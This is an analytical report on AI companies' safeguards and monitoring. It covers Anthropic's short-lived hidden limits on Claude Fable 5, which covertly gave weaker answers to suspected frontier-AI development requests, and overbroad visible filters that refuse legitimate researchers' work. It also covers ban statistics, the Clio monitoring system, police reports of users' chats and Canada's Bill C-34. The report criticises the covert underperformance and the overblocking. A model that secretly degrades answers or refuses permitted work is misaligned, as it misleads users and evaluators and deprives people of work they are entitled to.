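An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off Anthropic described. Suppose that 200 requests in a million really are for frontier development. A narrow hidden filter flags 300 requests, 180 correctly and 120 by mistake. A broad visible filter flags 2,000 requests, 190 correctly and 1,810 by mistake. If every mistake did the same harm, the hidden filter would be far better.

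The essay asks why, if silence works better, Anthropic did not also use it against hacking and biological weapons, which seem more urgent. Anthropic's statement suggests that it chose silence because a good visible filter takes time, not because silence is always better. Silence would also be dangerous in security work. If a hospital asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in its software and got a deliberately weak answer, it might conclude that the software was safe.

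### What the secrecy cost

A mistaken flag does more harm when it is hidden. In a comment on the essay, one user described being visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, but the user knew about it and found the older model's work good. A user who knows about a switch can rephrase the request, use a different product or complain. The 120 people whom the hidden filter flagged by mistake could do none of this, because they would not know that anything had happened.

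The secrecy also affects people the filter never flags. Suppose the same million requests include 50,000 from honest people working on machine learning, and that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of them for ordinary reasons. That makes 2,500 ordinary poor answers, against 120 that Anthropic weakened by mistake. Only about one poor answer in 22 would have been weakened, so a researcher who blamed Anthropic for a bad answer would nearly always be wrong. But she could not check, and every disappointing result would renew her suspicion.

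Safety researchers had particular reason to worry because many of them rely on AI models to write code, and some train models to learn how to make them safer. The essay's author reported that almost none of his friends in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and that they were "extremely hesitant to use Fable". Anthropic's purpose was to reduce the risks of AI, so scaring off the people who study those risks worked against it.

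The policy worked partly by making users doubt Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) counts the limits as a protection because they reduce other frontier developers' incentive to use the model for important research. Announcing a rule but enforcing it invisibly has this effect even when the filter misses a request, because a rival can't trust any answer. It also discourages honest academics, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

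Silent limits also keep users from reporting mistakes. According to the essay, Anthropic's earlier filters were oversensitive and improved partly because users complained. Anthropic could have looked for some mistakes itself, since its 30-day retention rule let it store every conversation with Fable 5. But a reviewer who reads a request for training code often can't tell whether it came from a rival company or a university, which the user could have explained. The author also feared that a silent filter could grow in scope without outsiders noticing, much as LinkedIn's list of extensions did.

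The hidden limits would also have made independent testing less reliable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI handled the visible switches to Opus 4.8 by publishing two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Vals AI could do this only because it could see the refusals. If the hidden limits had lowered Fable 5's score on a test of AI engineering, testers would have published the result as the model's real ability.

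It is less clear whether the secrecy would have worked against its targets. Another commenter on the essay argued that large rivals would learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the measure would mostly fool ordinary people. A reply pointed out that a company that has never seen Fable 5's full-strength work on AI research has nothing to compare them with. The reply seems right about the first few weeks, but over a longer period a rival with many engineers and several other AI models to consult is better placed to notice than one doctoral student.

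Anthropic also reported that early prototypes of the limits made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, in a way the company described as apparent distress. Because Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its models have experiences, it tracked this during development, and it found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. This criticism matters beyond Fable 5 because a company that loses trust over one safety measure will find it harder to win support for the next.

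Not all critics objected to the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, however frustrating they were, and treats the hidden limits as the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep others from building frontier models with its best system, even if part of the motive was commercial, but calls the first, hidden version a serious mistake. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the visible version but would still have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

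On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. It told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers on the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction and added a national-security argument for it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

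Anthropic admitted that making the limits visible had a drawback. A spokesperson told Goldman that "users may experience more false positives" while the company refined the filter. In the rewritten section 1.5, Anthropic explains that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. It also left out the 0.03% estimate, which applied to the narrower hidden filter, and gave no new one.

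Anthropic had chosen a hidden filter because a robust visible one would take too long, but it weakened that argument by announcing a visible one a day after the launch. It could avoid both secrecy and a long delay by accepting a blunter filter. Its choice was therefore between a few mistakes that nobody could see and a larger number that users could see and report.

As a compromise, Anthropic could have kept the narrow filter and told users a month later which answers it had weakened. Users could then have reported mistakes, and a delayed notice would have been much less useful than an immediate one to anyone testing the filter's limits. But a researcher might have spent that month building on a weakened answer, which an immediate refusal would have prevented.

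Anthropic also told developers, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Claude Code still contained the hidden marker at the time. The apology settled the dispute over Fable 5 but did not lead Anthropic to disclose this other hidden measure.

The hidden limits were in use for a few days at most. On 12 June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users until 1 July. Neither the apology nor the rewritten system card gives users from those days a way to learn whether the limits affected them.

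### How often the visible filter acts

Anthropic has not published how often the visible filter for AI development acts. The available figures combine several categories or cover other ones:

- At launch, according to Interconnects, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. That figure covered the filters that were visible at the time.
- The testing company Artificial Analysis, which tried Fable 5 before its release, saw a switch on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.
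- In a test of command-line programming, Anthropic itself recorded a refusal and a switch in 20.9% of attempts.

These rates are far above 0.03%, but the figures are not comparable. A session can contain hundreds of requests, and a single flagged request counts the whole session. Test questions also concentrate on difficult technical subjects, which ordinary users ask about less often. Still, the rates suggest that Anthropic's visible filters were blunt when Fable 5 came out.

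Anthropic's biology filter, which was visible to users, has improved. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could see these switches, for example when they asked about lab results, and complain about them. This supports the critics' argument about feedback, although Anthropic could also have found many of the mistaken switches in its own tests.

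For AI development, the best evidence is Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which states that false positives were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier development as of September. If that is right, Anthropic has regained some of the precision it gave up in June, but it published no rates. As a deterrent, it also charges for requests that these three filters refuse before Claude starts to answer, while such refusals in other categories are free. A researcher whom the filter flags by mistake may therefore pay for both the refusal and the answer from Opus, which gives her a stronger claim to know how often the filter makes such mistakes.

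The help page also tells users that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A safety researcher could trigger one by asking Fable 5 to summarise a paper about training methods. With a notice, she can guess the cause and remove the paper, whereas under the first version she would have got a worse summary and no notice.

The restriction has grown since June, as the essay's author feared, but publicly. The restricted work listed on the help page now includes writing kernels, the small programs that do a chip's core calculations, for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a similar filter applies to the newer Opus 5.5, which passes flagged requests to Opus 5 and notifies the user. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to reduce mistakes, but does not list them on the page.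 Two researchers could therefore send the same request and get different treatment. Each would see which model had answered, but neither could find out why Anthropic trusted one of them more.

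## Reading chats, banning accounts and calling the police

At worst, Claude Fable 5's hidden limits could give a user a bad answer. But when an AI company's software flags a chat about violence, the company can close the user's account or send the police to her home. Some users don't expect this. A woman arrested in Florida in autumn 2026 had been using Claude as a diary, according to the local sheriff.

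### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI and Anthropic deal with flagged chats in broadly the same way. Software flags conversations that seem to break the rules, and employees read the most serious ones and decide what to do. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company's reviewers consider whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists a warning, a suspension and the loss of the account as penalties for breaking the company's rules.

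| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads flagged chats | A small team, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | A human review team |
| Test for telling the police | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | An emergency involving imminent death or physical harm, which sharing data without delay may help avert |
| How strictly it applies the test | The user need not mention a target, a method or a time | Not published |

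Anthropic's test for reporting users is an exception in its privacy policy, summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The company normally gives user data to the authorities only when the law compels it to, but the exception permits it to report someone without requiring it to. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic doesn't publish who decides, how fast, what threshold applies, or what happens to the chats it reads but doesn't report.

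Human reviewers matter a great deal because violent plans are rare, so even good software will mostly flag harmless people. But a reviewer sees only the text, and a novelist and a killer can ask a chatbot the same question about guns. A reviewer who suspects a real plan can't safely ask the user about it.

For the same reason, the company has good grounds not to tell a dangerous user that it has called the police. Its case for secrecy is much stronger here than Anthropic's was for secretly weakening answers. But this reason justifies silence only until the police have dealt with the danger, and someone the company reported by mistake may never find out.

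### What 1.45 million bans show

Most people who lose their accounts are never reported to the police. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. Spending five minutes reading the chats from each account would take about 80 employees working eight hours a day, including weekends, so software probably made most of these decisions.

Banned users can ask for a review. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the same six months and reversed 1,700 bans. Users appealed about 3.6% of bans, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. Neither rate measures how often Anthropic bans the wrong people.

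The 3.6% measures how often banned users appeal. Guilty users can appeal in case it works, and innocent ones may not bother if they can switch to another chatbot or open a new account. The total also combines bans for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, for breaking its terms, and for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. If 1.3 million of the accounts belonged to spammers who never appealed, about 35% of the other 150,000 users did.

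The 3.3% leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own decisions, and a reviewer who looks at the same chat by the same rule will tend to repeat the same mistake. Reversals give only a rough minimum of 1,700 mistakes, or one ban in 850, and even that assumes that Anthropic never gives a guilty user a second chance. The true number could be far higher, depending on how many innocent users appealed and won:

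| Share of bans that were wrong | Wrong bans | Share of wrongly banned users who appealed and won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,900 | 59% |
| 1% | 14,500 | 12% |
| 10% | 145,000 | 1.2% |

Each row produces 1,700 reversals, so the published figures can't show which row is closest to the truth. Even the right row would not give the strict false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate users whom Anthropic bans, because calculating it also requires the number of legitimate users.

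Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans are mistaken by taking a random sample of a few thousand, including ones that nobody appealed, and having people who don't know the original decision review them. It could also report bans by type, since being wrongly accused of spam is very different from being wrongly accused of planning violence.

The same figures include 5,005 pieces of content that Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports. They don't include a count of the users Anthropic reported to the police for making threats.

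### Clio: finding misuse without reading chats

Staff at an AI company can't read millions of conversations a day, and most users wouldn't want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without employees reading the chats. It works as follows:

1. An AI model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what it is about, and leaves out private details. Software records simpler facts directly, such as the number of messages.
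2. The system turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. It throws away any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
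6. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that employees can explore on a map.

"Private" information here includes names and anything else that could identify a small number of people, such as a village of 100 or a business with 15 staff. The researchers could not guarantee privacy mathematically, because the system writes free text, so they tested it instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group that reached employees contained private information. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

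Clio is good at finding misuse that, like distillation, looks suspicious only across many chats. It uncovered a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam designed to rank well in search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems around new releases and major world events, and to find harmless kinds of conversation that its other detectors flagged too often and harmful kinds that they missed.

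The third step, which protects people's privacy, also makes Clio nearly useless against a dangerous person acting alone. If a single user plans an attack, his conversations form a group from one account, and Clio discards it. Better software couldn't fix this, because a system that reported groups from a single account would be reporting individuals.

Clio's output is also poor evidence against any individual in a group. At 94% accuracy, the system puts about one conversation in 17 in the wrong category. That error rate has little effect on a study of trends, but it is serious for a person who loses an account. Someone therefore has to look at the individual accounts in the group. Users' privacy then depends on Anthropic's rules about who may look, rather than on the design that kept employees away from their chats.

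Since then, Anthropic has put more effort into finding particular offenders. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic shared information from these cases with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Its pattern checks on business traffic partly follow Clio's approach, producing an alert without the text, but each alert concerns one customer, while Clio looks for patterns across many accounts.

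Anthropic also tracks some people by name. In July 2026 it told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect, a political magazine. It is unclear from that statement whether the tracking uses people's conversations with Claude.

### Tumbler Ridge

Anthropic and OpenAI have to read individual chats to find one dangerous person, and then they have to decide how to respond. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, says CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police,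 because it decided the messages did not show the "credible and imminent planning" its rules then required for a report.

On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

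Nobody can know whether a police report would have prevented the attack, which came about eight months after the ban. Police who visited in June might have found nothing they could act on. But the gap also shows a weakness in the rule, which requires imminent danger. That test suits a user who names tonight's victim, but it will nearly always miss one whose plans take months to form. The ban made matters slightly worse, because the company could no longer monitor a user it had worried about and the police didn't know to look.

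In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI can now see a risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software.

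At least part of OpenAI's change seems to have come before the shooting, because the letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". Global News asked when the new rules took effect and got no answer. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can recheck the accounts it recently banned for violence against the new ones. If OpenAI had the new criteria by the winter, such a check might have led it to report the attacker before February.

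OpenAI also faces lawsuits over its response to dangerous users. The family of a 12-year-old girl sued the company in March over Tumbler Ridge, and other victims' families have also sued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a separate case in California. A woman alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated her stalker's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. His chats included one titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI did not warn them.

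### Reports that brought the police

In the second half of 2026 several people came to the attention of the police because of what they had typed to a chatbot.

| Place and month | What the user allegedly wrote | Who told the police | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | He had bought a rifle, and Anthropic's chief executive was his target | Anthropic | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
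| Florida, August | Detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend | OpenAI | Arrested |
| Bonita Springs, Florida, September | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office | Anthropic, according to the arrest report | Charged with a felony |
| Katzrin, Israel, November | He threatened to kill his wife | An AI company, but reports disagree on which | Indicted on 29 November |

The evidence for these cases varies. The account of the murder plan that led to an arrest in August comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. According to the entry, OpenAI's system detected the threat and the company reported it to the FBI.

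In the Bonita Springs case, the arrest report describes a message at about five on a Saturday morning and another the next night about a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers passed them on, though Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled them. The charge is making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

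That charge depends less than people might assume on whether she meant to do it, because Florida punishes the threat itself if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person see it. A court would have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies, and the monitoring could help the prosecution because employees can read the chats. An arrest in such a case shows that the company found words the police took seriously, but not that she would have hurt anyone.

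The San Francisco case looks weaker. The user told a local newspaper that he was joking. Brinsa reports that he wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday. Anthropic said its process worked "as intended", but four days is a long time to wait if the danger was imminent. If it wasn't, it is unclear why the emergency exception applied. Anthropic may have found the messages late, which would explain the delay but raise doubts about the detector.

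Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy, according to The American Prospect. This limited how much of the user's data it shared, but it left the officers with an accusation and no way to judge the tone of his messages, which was the point in dispute. Sharing only the few threatening messages would have protected him better, because if he was joking, they were the best evidence of it.

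Anthropic was also the target of the threat. Most companies would call the police if a customer threatened to shoot their staff, and Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet. Days later, a man entered the company's lobby and said that someone would kill one of its executives, and guards stopped him. Still, people judging a threat to their own colleagues are not neutral, and a reviewer from outside the company could have checked the decision within an hour or two.

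In the Israeli case, police had evidence besides the chat. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that the man's wife told investigators he had threatened her directly, and that officers seized a gun he legally owned. He had asked the chatbot to delete the conversation. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of making threats.

The police have not explained how they got the chat. זמן ישראל's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026), an Israeli commentary, identifies the chatbot as Claude. Israelinfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован*, a Russian-language report, names ChatGPT and presumes that OpenAI sent the warning. The commentary is probably right, since it draws on the indictment, but neither company appears to have confirmed this. The public therefore can't tell which company's rule led to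 the arrest.

### Where to set the threshold

A company that reports more chats will miss fewer attackers but send the police to more harmless people. How many it should report depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a reviewer thinks that ignoring a real attacker is 100 times worse than reporting someone harmless. She should then report any user whose chance of attacking is above roughly 1%, because the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal at one in 101. About 99 in 100 of the people just above that threshold would be harmless. If she thinks ignoring an attacker is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 9%.

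This simple version assumes that a report would stop the attack. It also treats the harm of a mistaken report as fixed, when that harm depends mostly on how the police respond. A calm visit from an officer and a mental health worker does little damage and might even help, but armed officers at the door or a felony charge over a late-night message could ruin a life. So the right threshold for reporting in one country may be wrong in another, and an AI company with users around the world usually can't predict what its report will lead to.

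More reporting could also make some people more dangerous. A chatbot can talk down a man who tells it about his violent thoughts, or point him to a helpline, but if he expects a report, he may stop telling anyone. It is uncertain how many people would react this way. OpenAI raises a related concern in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, warning that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Zajko, an academic quoted in the same article, adds that police often lack the expertise to judge such material, including messages from people with mental health problems.

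Companies are under much more pressure to avoid missing a dangerous user than to avoid reporting someone wrongly. People across Canada heard about Tumbler Ridge, while the San Francisco user's side became known only because a newspaper obtained the police report and called him. The lawsuits against OpenAI accuse it of doing too little. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity will therefore report too many people, and outsiders will rarely hear about the mistakes.

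### Canada's search for a rule

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that Canadians need protection from imminent harm, in a way that respects their privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds", Global News reported. He did not propose a particular threshold.

Two months later he and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published an investigation into ChatGPT, which found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it collected data to train its early models. The investigation began in 2023 and didn't cover reports to the police. In paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026), Dufresne calls the duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" that Parliament might settle by changing the law.

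As a result of the investigation, OpenAI agreed to tell people who use ChatGPT without logging in, before they type their first message, that their chats may be reviewed, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The notice also advises them not to share sensitive information. It is a better general notice than a line in a privacy policy, but it mentions the review of chats alongside training and doesn't warn that a review could lead OpenAI to contact the police.

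Others disagree about whether companies should have a duty to report at all. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, and CIPPIC objects that companies now decide for themselves and answer to nobody when they get it wrong. In the column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) prefers making companies more open about what they do rather than requiring them to report. The two approaches can be combined. Without revealing anything useful to an attacker, a company could publish each year how many users it reported, to which countries' police, and how many of those reports ended without a charge.

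The Canadian government put forward Bill C-34 in June 2026. According to its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human support when the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or hurt others. A new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

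Services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The law firm BLG (2026) says they would also have to document their processes for notifying the police. These rules would largely answer Brinsa's complaint, because users could learn the thresholds before typing and a regulator could check how the company applied them.

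The guidelines could set a low threshold, since they would cover content that "may signal" that a person will do something that causes death or serious harm. The government's summary doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so the guidelines could cover someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Unless the Commission adds a stricter test, they could also cover many angry or unhappy people.

An opinion piece in the Epoch Times, reposted by a civil liberties group, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. This is plausible, although the government says the bill would not require services to proactively search for all harmful content. The Commission could weaken this incentive by making clear that a company won't be fined for a reasonable decision not to report.

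Government involvement also raises a constitutional question. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement that the justice minister tabled on 19 October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill may affect. The search protection restrains the state, so it applies less directly to a company that chooses to report a user. But the more closely the government directs such reports, the stronger the argument that they amount to a warrantless police search.

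The bill was still before Parliament in early December. Dufresne's latest comments on it, reported on 2 December in *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026), were about children's access to pornography. According to the government's summary, the bill would let social media users contest the removal of certain posts, but the summary describes no way for chatbot users to learn of a mistaken police report or correct it.

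## What experiments and surveys show about hidden and disclosed monitoring

Users who don't know that an AI company's staff may read their chats have no reason to hold back. Once they know, they may stop asking about an embarrassing illness or an extremist group, even though neither question breaks a rule. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Researchers have tried to measure it, and have also tested whether openness and explanations make people more willing to accept being watched or corrected. Hidden monitoring is hard to study directly, because asking people about a secret monitor reveals it to them.

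### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. The surveillance was already under way, so Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, could compare behavior before and after the public learned about it. He wanted to test whether surveillance deters people from lawful activity, a claim the US Supreme Court had dismissed as too speculative.

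Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a list of terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "Hamas". He collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures measures the immediate effect, and the change in slope shows whether it lasted.

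Views of the 48 articles fell by 995,085, about a third of the previous month's total. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement from the research centre where Penney was a fellow, put the drop at nearly 30%. Both figures overstate the effect. Fighting in Gaza raised views of the Hamas article to 1.2 million in July 2014, from about 72,000 in an ordinary month, which distorted the trend lines. Without that article, the drop was 24%. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% in June 2013, which leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures could explain.

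Penney then compared the 30 articles that people considered most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects.

| Articles | Number | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 30 | 26% | Yes |
| US security agencies and related topics | 23 | 19% | Yes, but not after a correction |
| Infrastructure, such as airports | 34 | 2% | No |
| The most popular articles | 26 | about 7% | No |

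Penney's text describes the 19% drop in the second row as not significant, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, which means that chance alone would produce so large a drop only about once in 100 times. Each month's views resemble the previous month's, which can make a simple model's results look more certain than they are. When Penney corrects for this, the drop for the security articles shrinks to 7% and could easily be chance, while the drop for the terrorism articles stays at 25%. Depending on the comparison, the immediate effect ranges from 7 to 24 points.

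The lasting effect is also smaller than it looks. Penney's figure of 38,160 fewer views a month for the terrorism articles is the change in the trend, from a rise of about 26,000 views a month to a fall of about 12,000.

Something other than surveillance could explain part of this. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent people to articles about terrorism that spring, in which case a return to normal would look like a chilling effect. Penney's model also didn't account for the time of year, and students look up less in June. Neither explains very well why views kept falling for another year. He couldn't tell whether people read the same things elsewhere, or which countries they were in.

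He also asked 415 people, recruited online, to rate the 48 topics from 1 to 5. They thought reading about them was unlikely to get anyone into trouble with the government (1.95 on average). When he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, the average was higher, at 2.62. That is still below the midpoint of 3, so the typical answer leaned towards reading about it anyway. The scores were above 3 for subjects such as car bombs and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser.

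Views of the Hamas article suggest that the chilling effect has a limit. The article drew more views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, than during the Gaza conflict of November 2012. Either people who badly wanted to understand a war looked it up anyway, or the war brought in readers who didn't think about surveillance. Surveillance probably deters idle curiosity most, which accounts for a good deal of how people learn about politics.

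### Holding back an unpopular opinion

Communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied what people are willing to say in front of others, rather than private decisions such as avoiding an article. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, her 2016 paper builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in a political minority are less likely to speak up.

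Stoycheff reminded some, but not all, of her roughly 250 participants that the NSA monitors what people do online. They all read an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State, then said what they thought most Americans felt about it and whether they would comment on it or share it. The participants who held back after the reminder were those who felt outnumbered and accepted the surveillance as necessary.

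That last result is a problem for anyone who judges monitoring by how many people accept it. A bank or an AI company could find in a survey that most of its users approve of its monitoring, even though the monitoring makes some users more cautious about what they write. The users who hold back may even be among those who approve.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, on one topic and on one occasion. Penney notes a large body of research on the "privacy paradox", the finding that people often say they worry about privacy but don't act on it. People could also hold back more than they admit. A government can prosecute someone, which a website can't do. An AI company is somewhere in between, because it can close an account or call the police.

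### Monitoring at work

Most of the experimental evidence on monitoring comes from workplaces, where employers log calls, record screens and time tasks. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. They compared monitored people with unmonitored people and, in a second analysis, compared different kinds of monitoring, such as more open and less open monitoring.

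In the first analysis, monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress across 21 samples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half the people in a study were monitored, a monitored worker would report more stress than an unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stress was higher whether employers monitored the task or the person, and whether they did so continuously or occasionally.

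The results for performance were weaker. The correlation with how well people did their main task was 0.11, and for performance overall it was 0.05, which could be chance. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) concluded in the final version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, that there was no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Employers who monitor staff to make them work better are therefore causing stress for little benefit. These results don't show whether monitoring helps fraud teams catch thieves.

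In the second analysis, openness about monitoring correlated with better attitudes (0.24 across 13 samples), a stronger sense of fair treatment (0.22) and higher satisfaction (0.38). But the link varied a lot from study to study, and in some settings openness may make no difference. Openness had almost no link with whether workers felt that monitoring invaded their privacy (−0.08 in three samples, which could be chance), so workers who know the rules seem to find monitoring fairer but no less intrusive.

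Ravid and colleagues could not tell whether openness about monitoring reduces stress, because only two samples measured both openness and stress. This is the largest gap in the workplace evidence. An employer who explains a monitoring system might calm people who had imagined something worse, or worry people who had never thought about it.

Giving workers some control over how and when their employer monitored them improved their attitudes about as much as openness did (0.24), and its correlation with fairness was 0.26. This supports the opt-out Bara and colleagues proposed for typing profiles. Most bank customers in Australia and New Zealand who are told about those profiles are given no control over them.

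The reason an employer gives for monitoring may also matter. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance when the employer gave a safety or administrative reason and −0.05 when it gave none, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the difference may not be real. The correlations with stress were similar, at 0.16 with a safety or administrative reason and 0.19 with none. The 0.16 is based on only four samples and could be due to chance, though Ravid and colleagues describe it as significant in their text. These results offer little evidence that people find monitoring less stressful when it is for their own protection.

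These effects are probably stronger for employees than for website visitors, because employees are monitored all day, can't easily leave, and may have pay that depends on the results. A website visitor is unlikely to feel much stress from a two-second bot check, but someone who uses a chatbot as a diary might feel it from being monitored.

### Explaining a decision

The evidence so far concerns telling people that monitoring exists. The companies in the earlier cases were even more reluctant to tell a user that they had acted against her, and why. The best evidence on this kind of disclosure comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators remove posts that break their community's rules. Only some moderators explain their removals.

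In 2019, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts to see how explaining a post's removal related to what users posted afterwards and whether moderators removed it. According to the abstract, posted in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on a forum for people who run online communities, users who got an explanation had lower odds of another removal, and explanations from automated moderators worked about as well as those from people. The second finding is useful for large companies, which often say they can't write to everyone they flag.

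However, moderators did not assign explanations at random. They may have explained more often to users who looked willing to learn, and those users would probably have behaved better anyway. Removals may also have fallen either because newcomers learned the right format or because spammers learned why a filter caught them and wrote spam that got past it, and the data can't easily separate the two. Since most people who break a Reddit rule are presumably not professional spammers, the result is good evidence for explaining decisions to ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about bot operators.

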